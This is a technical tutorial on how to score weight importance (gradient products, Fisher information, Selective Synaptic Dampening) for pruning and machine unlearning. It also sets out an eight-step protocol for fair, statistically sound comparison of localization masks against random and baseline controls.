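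In practice, a score averages over many examples, and the order of averaging and taking absolute values affects the result. Suppose $w\cdot g$ is 3 on one example and −3 on another. Averaging first gives a score of 0, while taking absolute values first gives 3.

SNIP uses the gradient of the loss on a whole batch, so it averages the gradients of individual examples before taking the absolute value. Once training has converged, the average gradient over the training data is close to zero for every weight, even if the gradients on individual examples are large. A SNIP ranking computed on that data then mainly reflects how far training fell short of convergence and which examples were sampled.

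In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) took the absolute value of each example's product before averaging. They pointed out that if the products have a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Their score therefore measures how much the product varies between examples, and can be large even when the average product is zero. They also found that pruning by the absolute change in the loss gave better accuracy than pruning by the signed change.

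Molchanov and colleagues applied the product to activations to decide which whole feature maps to remove from an image classifier. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, uses essentially the same product. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes later experiments on small image classifiers in which first-order and second-order scores both correlated well with the true effect of deletion. It reports that the researchers chose the first-order score because it was much faster to compute.

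The best order depends on the purpose. Averaging the gradients before taking absolute values favours weights that all the forget-set examples push in the same direction, which is useful before a training step on the whole set. Taking absolute values first also gives high scores to weights that different examples push in different directions.

### True and empirical Fisher information

Squaring the gradients before averaging is another way to stop them from cancelling, and it leads to the Fisher score. Consider a model that gives each possible label $y$ a probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for input $x$. In a language model, $y$ is the next token. The Fisher score of weight $i$ is the diagonal entry

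$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

It measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to a small change in the weight. The inputs come from data, but the labels come from the model's own predictions. Many implementations use the label in the data instead, which gives the empirical Fisher score:

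$$\tilde F_{ii} = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}$$

The empirical Fisher score is the average squared gradient of the ordinary prediction loss. It equals the square of the average gradient plus the variance of the gradient across examples. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) stress in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that, despite its name, it is not a sample estimate of the true Fisher score, because the labels come from a different distribution.

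The true Fisher score has a direct link to the Taylor expansion. For a smooth model, it equals the expected second derivative of the loss when the labels follow the model's predictions:

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[-\frac{\partial^2 \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i^2}\right]$$

The Hessian of the training loss averages the same second derivatives over the labels in the data, as *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains. The Hessian and the Fisher information therefore agree when the model's predicted probabilities match the process that produced the data. With the usual losses for regression and classification, they also agree when the model fits every example perfectly, or when its outputs before the loss are linear in the weights. Otherwise the true Fisher score approximates $H_{ii}$, and substituting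 it into the second-derivative score gives $\tfrac12w_i^2F_{ii}$, known as Fisher pruning.

The three-weight example satisfies the last condition. Half the squared error is, up to a constant, the negative log probability under a normal distribution with variance 1 centred on the prediction. Labels drawn from that distribution have an average squared error of 1, so the true Fisher score is each input squared, $(1, 100, 1)$, whatever the target. The empirical score matches it when the target is 3, but only because the error is 1. When the target is 4, the empirical score is zero, but $\tfrac12w^2F$, with the true score as $F$, gives $(2, 4.5, 0.5)$, the exact increase in loss from deleting each weight.

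For squared error, Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared error and so approaches zero as the fit becomes perfect. Classifiers and language models differ slightly in that their true Fisher score also shrinks as they become certain. Suppose a model choosing between two labels gives the correct one probability $p$. The squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit that determines $p$ is $(1-p)^2$ for the correct label (empirical Fisher) and averages $p(1-p)$ over the model's own labels (true Fisher). At $p = 0.99$ these are 0.0001 and 0.0099, while at $p = 0.5$, where the model is undecided, both are 0.25.

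An undecided example therefore counts 2,500 times as much as a near-certain one in the empirical score and about 25 times as much in the true score. If a forget set mixes facts the model predicts confidently with facts it predicts with little confidence, an empirical Fisher mask will mostly reflect the low-confidence facts. A researcher who wants to find where the high-confidence facts are stored has good reason to prefer the true score, or at least to check how the ranking changes without the uncertain examples.

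### How much the choice of estimator matters

Computing the inner average exactly requires a gradient for every possible label, which is practical for ten classes but not for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. As Kunstner and colleagues note, an unbiased estimate needs only one label per example, drawn from the model's predictions, so it takes about as much computation as the empirical score. The estimate is noisier, because a near-certain model will almost always draw its most probable label.

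Many programs use a cruder shortcut. Standard deep learning software returns the gradient of a whole batch, so the programmer squares that instead of squaring each example's gradient. For a batch of $B$ randomly drawn examples, with the gradient averaged over the batch, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bar g^{\,2}\bigr] = \mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the gradient across examples. The correct empirical score is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, so batching divides the part due to variation between examples by the batch size.

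Drawing labels from the model removes the bias. With these labels, the expected gradient is zero on every input because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the products of gradients from different examples average to zero. Multiplying the squared batch-average gradient by $B$ then gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher score. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) explains that this doesn't work when the labels come from the data.

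Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared the options using elastic weight consolidation. This method trains a network on one task after another and penalizes changes to weights with high Fisher scores on earlier tasks. The harder of two benchmarks divided the image dataset CIFAR-10 into five tasks. The figures are averages over 30 runs, with the strength of the penalty tuned separately for each option:

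| How the Fisher score was computed | Final accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples per task | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| One label drawn from the model | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Empirical, squared by batch | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

Using any Fisher score was far better than using none. The exact version did best, but its lead of 1.6 percentage points over the empirical version is modest given the standard errors. Computing the exact score on 500 examples took about as much compute as the batched shortcut and did slightly better, so van de Ven recommends reducing the number of examples before approximating the score. On the easier benchmark, made from handwritten digits, the options reached nearly the same accuracy, but the best penalty strength was orders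 of magnitude higher for the batched version than for the exact one, so a strength tuned for one estimator may fail with another.

Li and colleagues tested a substitute for the empirical Fisher score that takes even less computation. They used the running average of squared batch gradients that the optimizer Adam keeps during training. When they pruned 75% of an image classifier's weights, this average did slightly worse than the Fisher score and much better than a random mask. They also compared the two scores in the FISH mask, a method that uses Fisher scores to choose which weights to fine-tune. They fine-tuned BERT-Large, kept the changes to the top-scoring half of the weights and returned the rest to their pretrained values. The two scores gave almost identical results.

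These experiments suggest that the estimator makes little difference to a broad measure of importance once other settings have been tuned. They are weaker evidence about localization, because a mask that keeps half of a model's changes can include many wrong weights and still work, while a mask meant to find one fact may select 1% of the weights or fewer.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Like the Wanda score, a weight's Fisher score can be high on a forget set simply because the weight matters for all data. Dividing it by the weight's score on other data can correct for this. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) built an unlearning method on this ratio in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*.

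Let $F_{f,i}$ be the Fisher score of weight $i$ on the forget set and $F_{D,i}$ its score on the full training data. Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, selects the weight if

$$F_{f,i} > \alpha\,F_{D,i}$$

and multiplies each selected weight by the shrinkage factor

$$\beta_i = \min\left(\frac{\lambda F_{D,i}}{F_{f,i}},\,1\right)$$

The other weights keep their values, and the method involves no further training. The threshold $\alpha$ sets how specific to the forget set a weight must be before the method shrinks it, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it shrinks. With $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, which Foster and colleagues used for most of their experiments on the image classifier ResNet18, a weight with a ratio of 5 is unchanged, while one with a ratio of 50 shrinks to a fiftieth of its value.

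Foster and colleagues first considered comparing the forget set with the retain set, but the retain set changes with every forgetting request. Using the full data instead lets a developer compute $F_D$ once, store it and discard the data. The retain set and the full data are almost the same when the forget set is small.

In one test, SSD made ResNet18 forget the rocket class of CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes of equal size, by changing 1.7% of the parameters. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to 0, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. A membership inference attack, which predicts from the model's outputs whether an image was in the training data, identified 93.4% of the rocket images as training data before unlearning and 2.2% afterwards, compared with 1.0% for a model retrained without rockets. SSD took about two minutes and retraining took thirty.

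As in the early studies of SalUn, the comparisons are only between complete methods, so they do not show how much of SSD's success is due to the Fisher ratio.

The shrinkage factor has less influence than its formula suggests. Every selected weight has a ratio above $\alpha$, so $\beta_i$ is always below $\lambda/\alpha$. With the usual settings, each selected weight therefore loses more than 90% of its value, which is close to deletion. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*, found that changing $\lambda$ made little difference to the rocket test, except that setting it to zero sharply reduced accuracy. They fixed it at 1.

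The threshold matters much more, and its meaning depends on the size of the forget set. If the forget set makes up a share $q$ of the data and $F_{r,i}$ is the score on the retain set, then

$$F_{D,i} = q\,F_{f,i} + (1-q)\,F_{r,i}$$

so the ratio $F_{f,i}/F_{D,i}$ can never exceed $1/q$. For a forget set with 1% of the data, a threshold of 10 selects weights whose score on the forget set is more than 11 times their score on the retain set. For a forget set with 5% of the data, the same threshold requires a factor of 19. If the forget set is 10% of the data, no weight can pass.

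Schoepf and colleagues found that the workable range varied by task. It was about 10 to 80 when they removed rockets as a whole class, and about 5 to 25 when rockets were part of a broader vehicle class. They therefore selected a fixed share of weights with the highest ratios, using a formula that gives less than 1% of the weights when the forget set is 1% of the data. This makes the method easier to use as a baseline, since a researcher can directly set the share of weights it selects.

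Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, found that the original SSD code squares batch gradients, although the method calls for squaring each example's gradient. Its scores therefore depend on how the examples are batched. The formula for batches suggests that this shortcut would also inflate the ratio of single-class to full-data scores, so the same threshold would select more weights. Images from a single class probably push many weights in the same direction, so much of their score survives batching. In the full data, the average gradient is close to zero, so batching removes most of the score.

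Lanyon and colleagues corrected the code and ran both versions on 75 trained models for each dataset, without adjusting $\alpha$. They report that the correction brought results closer to retraining, but its effect on stability was mixed. The variance across models in accuracy on the retained classes fell from 22.7 to 0.6 when they removed part of a broader class, but the variance in accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 0.1 to 455 (a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points) when they removed whole classes. An obvious explanation is that a threshold tuned for the batched scores is too strict for the correct ones. Researchers who use SSD as a baseline should retune the threshold after any change to the estimator.

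Dividing by small numbers can also inflate the ratio. A weight that hardly matters for any data can still have a high ratio if its score on the full data is even closer to zero. Shrinking such a weight does no harm, but under a fixed budget it takes the place of one that might matter.

### The rescaling test

Two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same outputs. Comparing a score across such networks tests whether it depends on what they compute or only on the particular weights they use.

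A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all its incoming weights and its bias by 10 makes its output ten times larger. Dividing all its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this, so the next layer receives the same values as before. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre et al., 2024) shows that distances measured directly between weights can become arbitrarily large under such changes, even though the network's function stays the same.

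Suppose a unit has one incoming weight $u=1$ and one outgoing weight $v=3$. The input is 2, so the unit outputs 2 and the prediction is 6. If the target is 5, the error is 1 and the scores are as follows.

| | $u$ before | $v$ before | $u$ after | $v$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Gradient | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Squared gradient | 36 | 4 | 0.36 | 400 |
| $\lvert w\cdot g\rvert$ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
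| True change in loss on deletion | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The rescaling reverses the rankings by magnitude and by squared gradient. Each weight's true Fisher score also changes, by a factor of 100, because it too squares a gradient. The product $|w\cdot g|$ stays the same because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows. The scores $\tfrac12w^2H$ and $\tfrac12w^2F$ also stay the same, because the second derivative $H$ and the Fisher score $F$ shrink by the square of that factor.

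The two products in the table are equal because the products $w\cdot g$ of a ReLU unit's incoming weights, including the bias, have the same sum as those of its outgoing weights. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proved this for every ReLU unit. Rescaling a unit therefore cannot shift importance measured by $w\cdot g$ from one layer to the next.

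For Wanda, the result depends on which weights are compared. Rescaling makes the score of each of the unit's incoming weights ten times higher, which changes a ranking across the whole layer. But those weights form one row of the weight matrix, so ranking within rows, as Sun and colleagues prefer, gives the same mask as before. The scores of the outgoing weights don't change, because the smaller weights multiply larger inputs. SSD also passes the test, because rescaling multiplies the Fisher scores on the forget set and on the full data by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

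The test has become a standard check on proposed scores. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), for example, shows that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder units ranked by activation variance, and proposes a score that rescaling does not change. This rescaling is not exact for the smoother functions that many language models use instead of ReLU, but transformers allow similar rescalings elsewhere. In an attention block, multiplying the value matrix and its bias by 10 and dividing the output matrix by 10 leaves the block's output unchanged. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, a single magnitude threshold removed almost all of these two matrices.

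A score can pass the test and still be inaccurate. In the three-weight example, $|w\cdot g|$ ranked a weight that could be removed without increasing the loss above one that could not. Failing the test is more serious for some uses, such as claiming that certain weights store a fact, because that claim should not depend on an arbitrary choice of units. A raw magnitude or Fisher ranking across layers is therefore weak support for it.

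Scale dependence is less of a problem for a team that only wants to know which weights to train, because training itself depends on the scale of the weights. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling a unit changes the relative speeds at which its incoming and outgoing weights change direction. After the rescaling in the table, plain gradient descent would lower the loss mainly by moving $v$, as the squared gradient indicates. Rescaling also affects the movement score. Although each of its terms is a product of weight and gradient, the rescaled network would follow a different path through training and accumulate different terms.

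### Computing costs

The scores differ in how many network passes and stored values they require. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass and requires keeping activations in memory. The table excludes memory for the model and those activations.

| Score | Passes | Extra numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | None | None |
| Wanda | One forward pass over the sample | One per layer input |
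| $\lvert g\rvert$ or $\lvert w\cdot g\rvert$, averaged first | One forward and one backward pass over the sample, in batches | One per weight |
| $\lvert w\cdot g\rvert$, absolute value first | The same, with separate gradients for each example | Two per weight |
| Empirical Fisher | The same, with separate gradients for each example | Two per weight |
| True Fisher, drawn labels | The same as the empirical Fisher, or batches with more noise | Two per weight |
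| True Fisher, exact | One backward pass for each example and possible label | Two per weight |
| Optimal Brain Damage | A forward pass, a backward pass and a recursion about as costly as the backward pass | Two per weight |
| SSD | Empirical Fisher on the full data once, then on each forget set | Three per weight |
| Movement | A fine-tuning run | One per weight, plus the needs of training |
| Deleting each weight in turn | One forward pass over the sample per weight, plus one | One per weight |

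For a model with 7 billion parameters, storing one 32-bit number per weight takes 28 gigabytes. A program can use less memory by processing one layer's gradients at a time and adding them to the running totals. It can also keep the scores for Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) on disk until it needs them.

The number of passes can be a poor guide to running time. Computing separate gradients for each example often requires processing examples one by one, which leaves most of a graphics processor's capacity unused. Special libraries can compute the squared gradients for each example in a single batched backward pass, but Li and colleagues point out that one of them, BackPACK, does not support layer normalization, a standard part of transformers. In their experiments, computing the Fisher score took 2.5 seconds for pruning a small image classifier, about 12 minutes for the FISH mask on BERT-Large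 and about 8 hours for merging eight fine-tuned versions of a larger language model.

Estimating Optimal Brain Damage scores, which use second derivatives, took 30 times as long as estimating the first-order score in Molchanov and colleagues' implementation, although they thought a better implementation might be only 50% slower. Reusing Adam's running average takes almost no extra computation, but developers rarely publish it with a model's weights. A researcher studying someone else's model will therefore usually have to compute gradients on a sample of data.

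## Setting up a fair comparison

When a researcher compares an interpretability method's mask with other masks, each mask and its training runs form one arm of the experiment. The arms should differ only in which weights their masks select, but budgets, learning rates and stopping points can easily differ too, and any of these differences can determine the result. The eight steps below use unlearning as the example. Most also apply to fine-tuning and, with ablation in place of training, to circuits.

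### 1. Fix the unit

Every method in the comparison should select the same kind of unit, such as single weights, value vectors, matrix columns or attention heads. A mask of single weights can take the few best entries from each of thousands of vectors, while a mask of whole vectors has to take every entry of the vectors it selects. Comparing the two would mix the effect of the ranking with the effect of the unit. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared about ten ways of choosing parameters for unlearning. In the main experiments, all of them selected columns of the second MLP matrix, which are the value vectors because the software stores that matrix transposed.

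Some methods must be converted to the common unit, which can weaken them. Lee and colleagues used value vectors as the common unit, but two of their three localization methods were designed for other units. WAGLE scores single weights, so they averaged the scores of the weights in each value vector. MemFlex selects modules of LoRA, a technique that fine-tunes a model through small added matrices. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may depart from what the methods' designers intended.

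Averaging can hide a good selection. Suppose four of a vector's 4,096 entries score 100 and the rest score 0. The vector's average is about 0.1, so it ranks below a vector whose entries all score 0.2. WAGLE's scores can also be negative, so large positive and negative entries in the same vector can cancel. A researcher who converts a method to another unit should therefore also run it in its original unit, with a random control in that unit, as Lee and colleagues did for WAGLE.

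### 2. Match the budget

Each arm of the comparison should be allowed to change the same number of parameters, since changing more parameters gives an arm more ways to lower the loss. Two masks with the same number of units can contain very different numbers of parameters if the units vary in size. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds neurons in order of score until they contain 30% of the model's parameters.

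A large budget makes it hard to tell masks apart. Habbati and colleagues measure the overlap between two masks by the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. If each mask selects a share $r$ of the weights and one of them is random, the expected index is about

$$\frac{r}{2-r}$$

Two random masks that each select 10% of the weights have an expected intersection-over-union of about 0.05. This rises to 0.33 at a budget of 50% and 0.67 at 80%. At 80%, a random mask also contains, on average, four fifths of the weights that matter. WAGLE's original procedure trains 80% of the weights, so if WAGLE and a random mask perform similarly at that budget, the result is less informative than it would be at 10%. It is best to test several budgets, as Habbati and colleagues did when they repeated part of their comparison at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%.

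### 3. Include controls for different explanations

An interpretability method's mask may work well for reasons unrelated to its account of the model. Each of these five controls tests one such reason:

| Control | Units it selects | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | A random draw from the whole model | Any restriction of this size works |
| Layer-matched random | As many units in each layer as the method's mask, drawn at random within the layer | Only the number of units in each layer matters |
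| Magnitude | The largest weights | Generally important weights work |
| $\lvert w\cdot g\rvert$ | The highest scores on the forget set | Sensitivity to the forget set is enough |
| Fisher ratio | The highest ratio of forget-set to retain-set Fisher scores | Sensitivity specific to the forget set is enough |

The layer-matched control is necessary because many methods rank units across the whole model at once. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, for example, layers with higher total scores contribute more neurons to the mask. Such a mask differs from a uniform random one in how many neurons it takes from each layer and in which ones it takes. If it beats the uniform control but not the layer-matched one, only its division of the budget among layers helped. When the unit is a single weight, the control should also match the number of weights selected in each matrix.

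For the Fisher ratio, it does not matter whether the denominator uses the retain set or, as in Selective Synaptic Dampening, the full data. Let $R$ be the ratio of a weight's forget-set score to its retain-set score. With $q$ as the forget set's share of the data, the formula for $F_D$ in the previous section gives

$$\frac{F_f}{F_D} = \frac{R}{qR+1-q}$$

which always rises with $R$. The two versions therefore rank the weights identically and select the same mask under a fixed budget. The choice of comparison group can still matter. Lanyon and colleagues describe a variant, LFSSD, that divides each ratio by the largest ratio in its layer to stop layers with large gradients from dominating the selection.

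Two further reference points help interpret the results. An arm that trains every weight shows whether restricting the update has any effect. A model retrained without the forget set, if retraining is feasible, shows what successful forgetting looks like. The researcher should choose all the controls before seeing any results, since someone who tries ten baselines and reports the three weakest can make almost any method look good. Qian and colleagues chose the competing methods for their tests on the LACUNA benchmark before they examined the outcomes.

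### 4. Give every score the same data

Interpretability methods often use more information than the simplest baseline scores do. WAGLE starts from the product of weight and gradient on the forget set and subtracts a term that contains the retain-set gradient. MemFlex selects units with a large forget-set gradient that points in a different direction from the retain-set gradient. If the only baseline is $|w\cdot g|$ on the forget set, either method could outperform it just because it uses the retain set.

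The baseline scores should use the same examples as the interpretability method, in the same format and with the same contrast. If the method compares forget-set prompts with retain-set prompts, the Fisher ratio should use those same prompts. If it compares a sentence about France with the same sentence about Italy, a gradient score can use the difference in loss between those two sentences. If the baseline then does as well as the method, the contrast probably explains the method's success, but if the method still does better, its advantage must come from how it uses the data.

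### 5. Train every arm in the same way and tune it equally

All arms should start from the same model and use the same forgetting objective, optimizer, number of steps and order of examples. A mask that suits one objective may not suit another. In Qian and colleagues' tests, one selection method ranked first of ten with NPO and eighth with SimNPO, while another rose from eighth to second. A researcher who wants to make a general claim about a mask should therefore repeat the whole comparison with a second objective.

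The weights outside the mask also have to stay frozen, and multiplying the gradient by the mask may not be enough to ensure this. Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step, and momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, can keep moving a weight whose current gradient is zero. Habbati and colleagues hold the frozen weights at their starting values and set their momentum to zero at every step. Comparing the frozen weights before and after training is an easy way to check that they haven't changed.

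The learning rate is harder to equalize. As the previous section showed, the first step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradients inside the mask. A random 10% mask contains about 10% of that sum on average, while a mask of the largest gradients may contain most of it. At the same learning rate, the loss therefore falls more slowly at first with the random mask, and after a fixed number of steps the random mask may look worse only because training has not finished.

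*Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) measured how the best learning rate changes with mask size. For an image model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the best rate was 0.00001 when training the whole model, 0.001 for a random 1% of the weights, 0.01 for 0.1% and 0.1 for 0.01%. The paper found that smaller masks make the loss surface flatter, so large steps remain stable, and that the solutions lie further from the starting point, so small steps may not reach them. A random control trained at the rate for full fine-tuning can therefore be far too weak.

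Each arm should have its own search, with the same wide range of rates and the same number of trials. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that finding a good setting for an unlearning method can take up to seven rounds of tuning, so one arm could easily be tuned more than another. As an invented example, suppose seven settings are equally good and random variation has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the seven will score about 4 points above the average by luck, an advantage that a control with a single trial does not get.

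Tuning on separate data keeps this luck out of the reported score. Boglioni and colleagues tuned their unlearning methods on invented people who appear in neither the forget set nor the retain set of the final test. Good tuning can also change how methods rank. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) found that it greatly improved older methods based on gradient ascent, which could then outperform many newer ones.

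Habbati and colleagues instead used one learning rate for all their main arms, the default from SalUn's published code. This isolates the effect of the mask more strictly, but it tests every mask at a rate chosen for one of them. If the default favours any arm, it is probably the SalUn mask, so the design is a reasonable way to test whether SalUn's advantage is real but a poor way to show that its mask is better.

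### 6. Compare whole curves or match retention

As unlearning continues, a model usually forgets more of the forget set and loses more of what it should keep. If one arm forgets more and the other retains more, a single result from each does not show which mask is better, because the first arm may have trained further. Lee and colleagues address this with two measures they call AUES and MU95.

Both rely on model mixing, which Wang and colleagues introduced into unlearning evaluation. The researcher unlearns strongly once and then takes weighted averages of the original parameters $\theta_o$ and the unlearned parameters $\theta_u$:

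$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

Lee and colleagues raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 models with gradually stronger forgetting from a single training run. These models lie on a straight line between the two endpoints, so they may differ from the intermediate models from training.

**AUES** stands for the area under the extraction strength curve. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the experimenter has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. For an answer with $|y|$ tokens,

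$$\mathrm{ES} = 1-\frac{k}{|y|}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens that is enough. If a model needs the first 2 tokens of a 10-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.8. Lee and colleagues define forget strength as 1 minus the average on the forget set, and retain strength as the average on the retain set. AUES is the area under the curve of forget strength against retain strength, so a higher value means that the arm forgets more for the same retention. To make the curves comparable, they adjust the learning rate until the fully unlearned model's forget strength is close to 1, stopping short of destroying the model.

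**MU95** measures forget quality at the point where model utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. Both measures come from TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Model utility is a harmonic mean of scores for abilities the model should keep. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set with those of a model that never trained on it. Lee and colleagues report forget quality on a logarithmic scale, where values are negative and those closer to zero are better.

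In an invented example, a model starts with a utility of 0.60, so the target is 0.57. One mixed model has a utility of 0.58 and a forget quality of −12, and the next has 0.56 and −10. Interpolating between them gives an MU95 of −11.

AUES and MU95 can disagree. For example, one mask may do better when forgetting is light and another when it is strong, so the two can have similar areas but different MU95 values. AUES summarizes the whole trade-off, including levels of damage that no developer would accept, while MU95 covers a single realistic level. Plotting the full curves shows where any difference arises.

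Wang and colleagues tested five measures under four attacks: manipulative prompts, attempts to read answers from intermediate layers, brief retraining, and random changes to 5% of the tokens. They checked whether scores before an attack predicted scores after it, across two language models, three sizes of forget set and four unlearning methods. They chose extraction strength because it was the most reliable overall.

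Extraction strength requires an exact match. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out that it can therefore miss a nearly verbatim answer. Suppose a model reproduces a 20-token answer except for the 19th token. The experimenter has to supply 19 tokens before the rest is correct, so extraction strength is only 0.05, and the model appears to have forgotten almost everything. The share of correct tokens, which is 0.95 here, would reveal the problem.

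### 7. Repeat over trained models and masks

Two models that differ only in their training seed can respond differently to unlearning. Many studies still train one model and repeat only the unlearning. To measure the variation due to the training seed, Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers for each dataset and ran each unlearning method 10 times on every classifier.

Let $\sigma_{\text{train}}^2$ be the variance due to the training seed and $\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2$ the variance between unlearning runs on the same model. With $I$ trained models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

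$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{J}\right)$$

More unlearning runs on the same model shrink only the second term. For UNSIR, which makes a classifier forget a class by training it on specially constructed noise, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 between models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. According to the formula, ten unlearning runs on one model leave a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, and even an unlimited number would leave 6.2. One run on each of ten models reduces it to 2.5.

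The relative importance of the training seed and the unlearning seed varies by method. For random relabelling, the unlearning seed often mattered more. Selective Synaptic Dampening, once Lanyon and colleagues had corrected its code, always gave the same result on the same model, so repeating it on that model added no information. Magnitude masks are also fixed once the model is trained, although training under them may still vary.

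When training is expensive, it can be worth running unlearning several times per model. Lanyon and colleagues show that, for a fixed amount of compute, the best number of runs per model is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}$$

where $c_{\text{train}}$ and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ are the costs of one training run and one unlearning run. If the variances are equal and training costs 16 times as much, this gives four runs per model.

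For language models, a new training seed usually means fine-tuning the same pretrained model again on the facts to be forgotten. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a model with about 1 billion parameters on TOFU with five seeds, and each run took roughly ten minutes. For some unlearning methods, the results ranged over nearly all possible outcomes.

Every arm should use the same set of trained models, so that the researcher can compare the arms model by model and remove the variation that affects them all equally. The researcher should recompute the masks for each model and draw new random controls each time, so that the results don't depend on a single mask. Small leads can easily disappear in new runs. In one of Qian and colleagues' comparisons, their method led a competitor by 0.014 points over nine runs, but the competitor led by 0.861 points when they repeated the experiment with new seeds.

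### 8. Test robustness as well as output

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the underlying facts, so two masks with the same forget–retain curve may differ in how easily someone can recover those facts. Boglioni and colleagues test this by training the unlearned model further on personal data about other invented people. They then prompt it 200 times about each of 100 people in the forget set and count a leak if any response reveals the information.

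Habbati and colleagues train a simple linear classifier on the internal features of image classifiers to test whether the forgotten class can still be recognized from them. In another test, prototype recovery, they average the features of five images from that class and check whether other images of the class lie closer to this average than to the averages of the other classes.

Such tests need a reference point, because an attack can succeed even when no memory remains. On CIFAR-10, prototype recovery identified 41.5% of the forgotten-class images in models retrained without that class, and 25.5% in untrained networks. A recovery rate of 40% would therefore not be evidence of incomplete forgetting. The attack should also be equally strong in every arm of the comparison, with the same data, number of steps and amount of tuning.

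### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test cannot show that two masks work equally well. A large p-value means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may be equally compatible with a large one, especially after a few noisy runs. Lee and colleagues, for instance, compared unlearning in a planted location with unlearning elsewhere, using five seeds, and every p-value was above 0.3. They detected no difference, but these p-values do not show how large a difference the data can rule out.

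Equivalence testing begins by fixing a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, then checks separately whether the data rule out a true difference of $-\delta$ or lower and one of $\delta$ or higher. For paired results with mean difference $\bar d$ and standard error $\mathrm{SE}$, it calculates

$$t_1=\frac{\bar d+\delta}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad t_2=\frac{\delta-\bar d}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

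The arms are equivalent within the margin at the 5% level if both values exceed the critical value (1.83 for ten pairs). This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

The following figures are invented. A researcher compares an interpretability mask with a random mask on ten trained models, using an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points. On average, the interpretability mask scores 0.6 points lower. If the standard error is 1.0, $t_1$ is 4.4 and $t_2$ is 5.6, so the arms are equivalent within that margin. If the standard error is 4.0, the values are 1.1 and 1.4, and the result is inconclusive. In the third row, the difference is real but too small to matter.

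| Mean difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.0 | −2.4 to 1.2 | No significant difference | Equivalent |
| −0.6 | 4.0 | −7.9 to 6.7 | No significant difference | Not established |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.4 to −0.6 | Significant difference | Equivalent |

The ordinary test gives the same result in the first two rows, but only the first row supports the claim that the masks work equally well.

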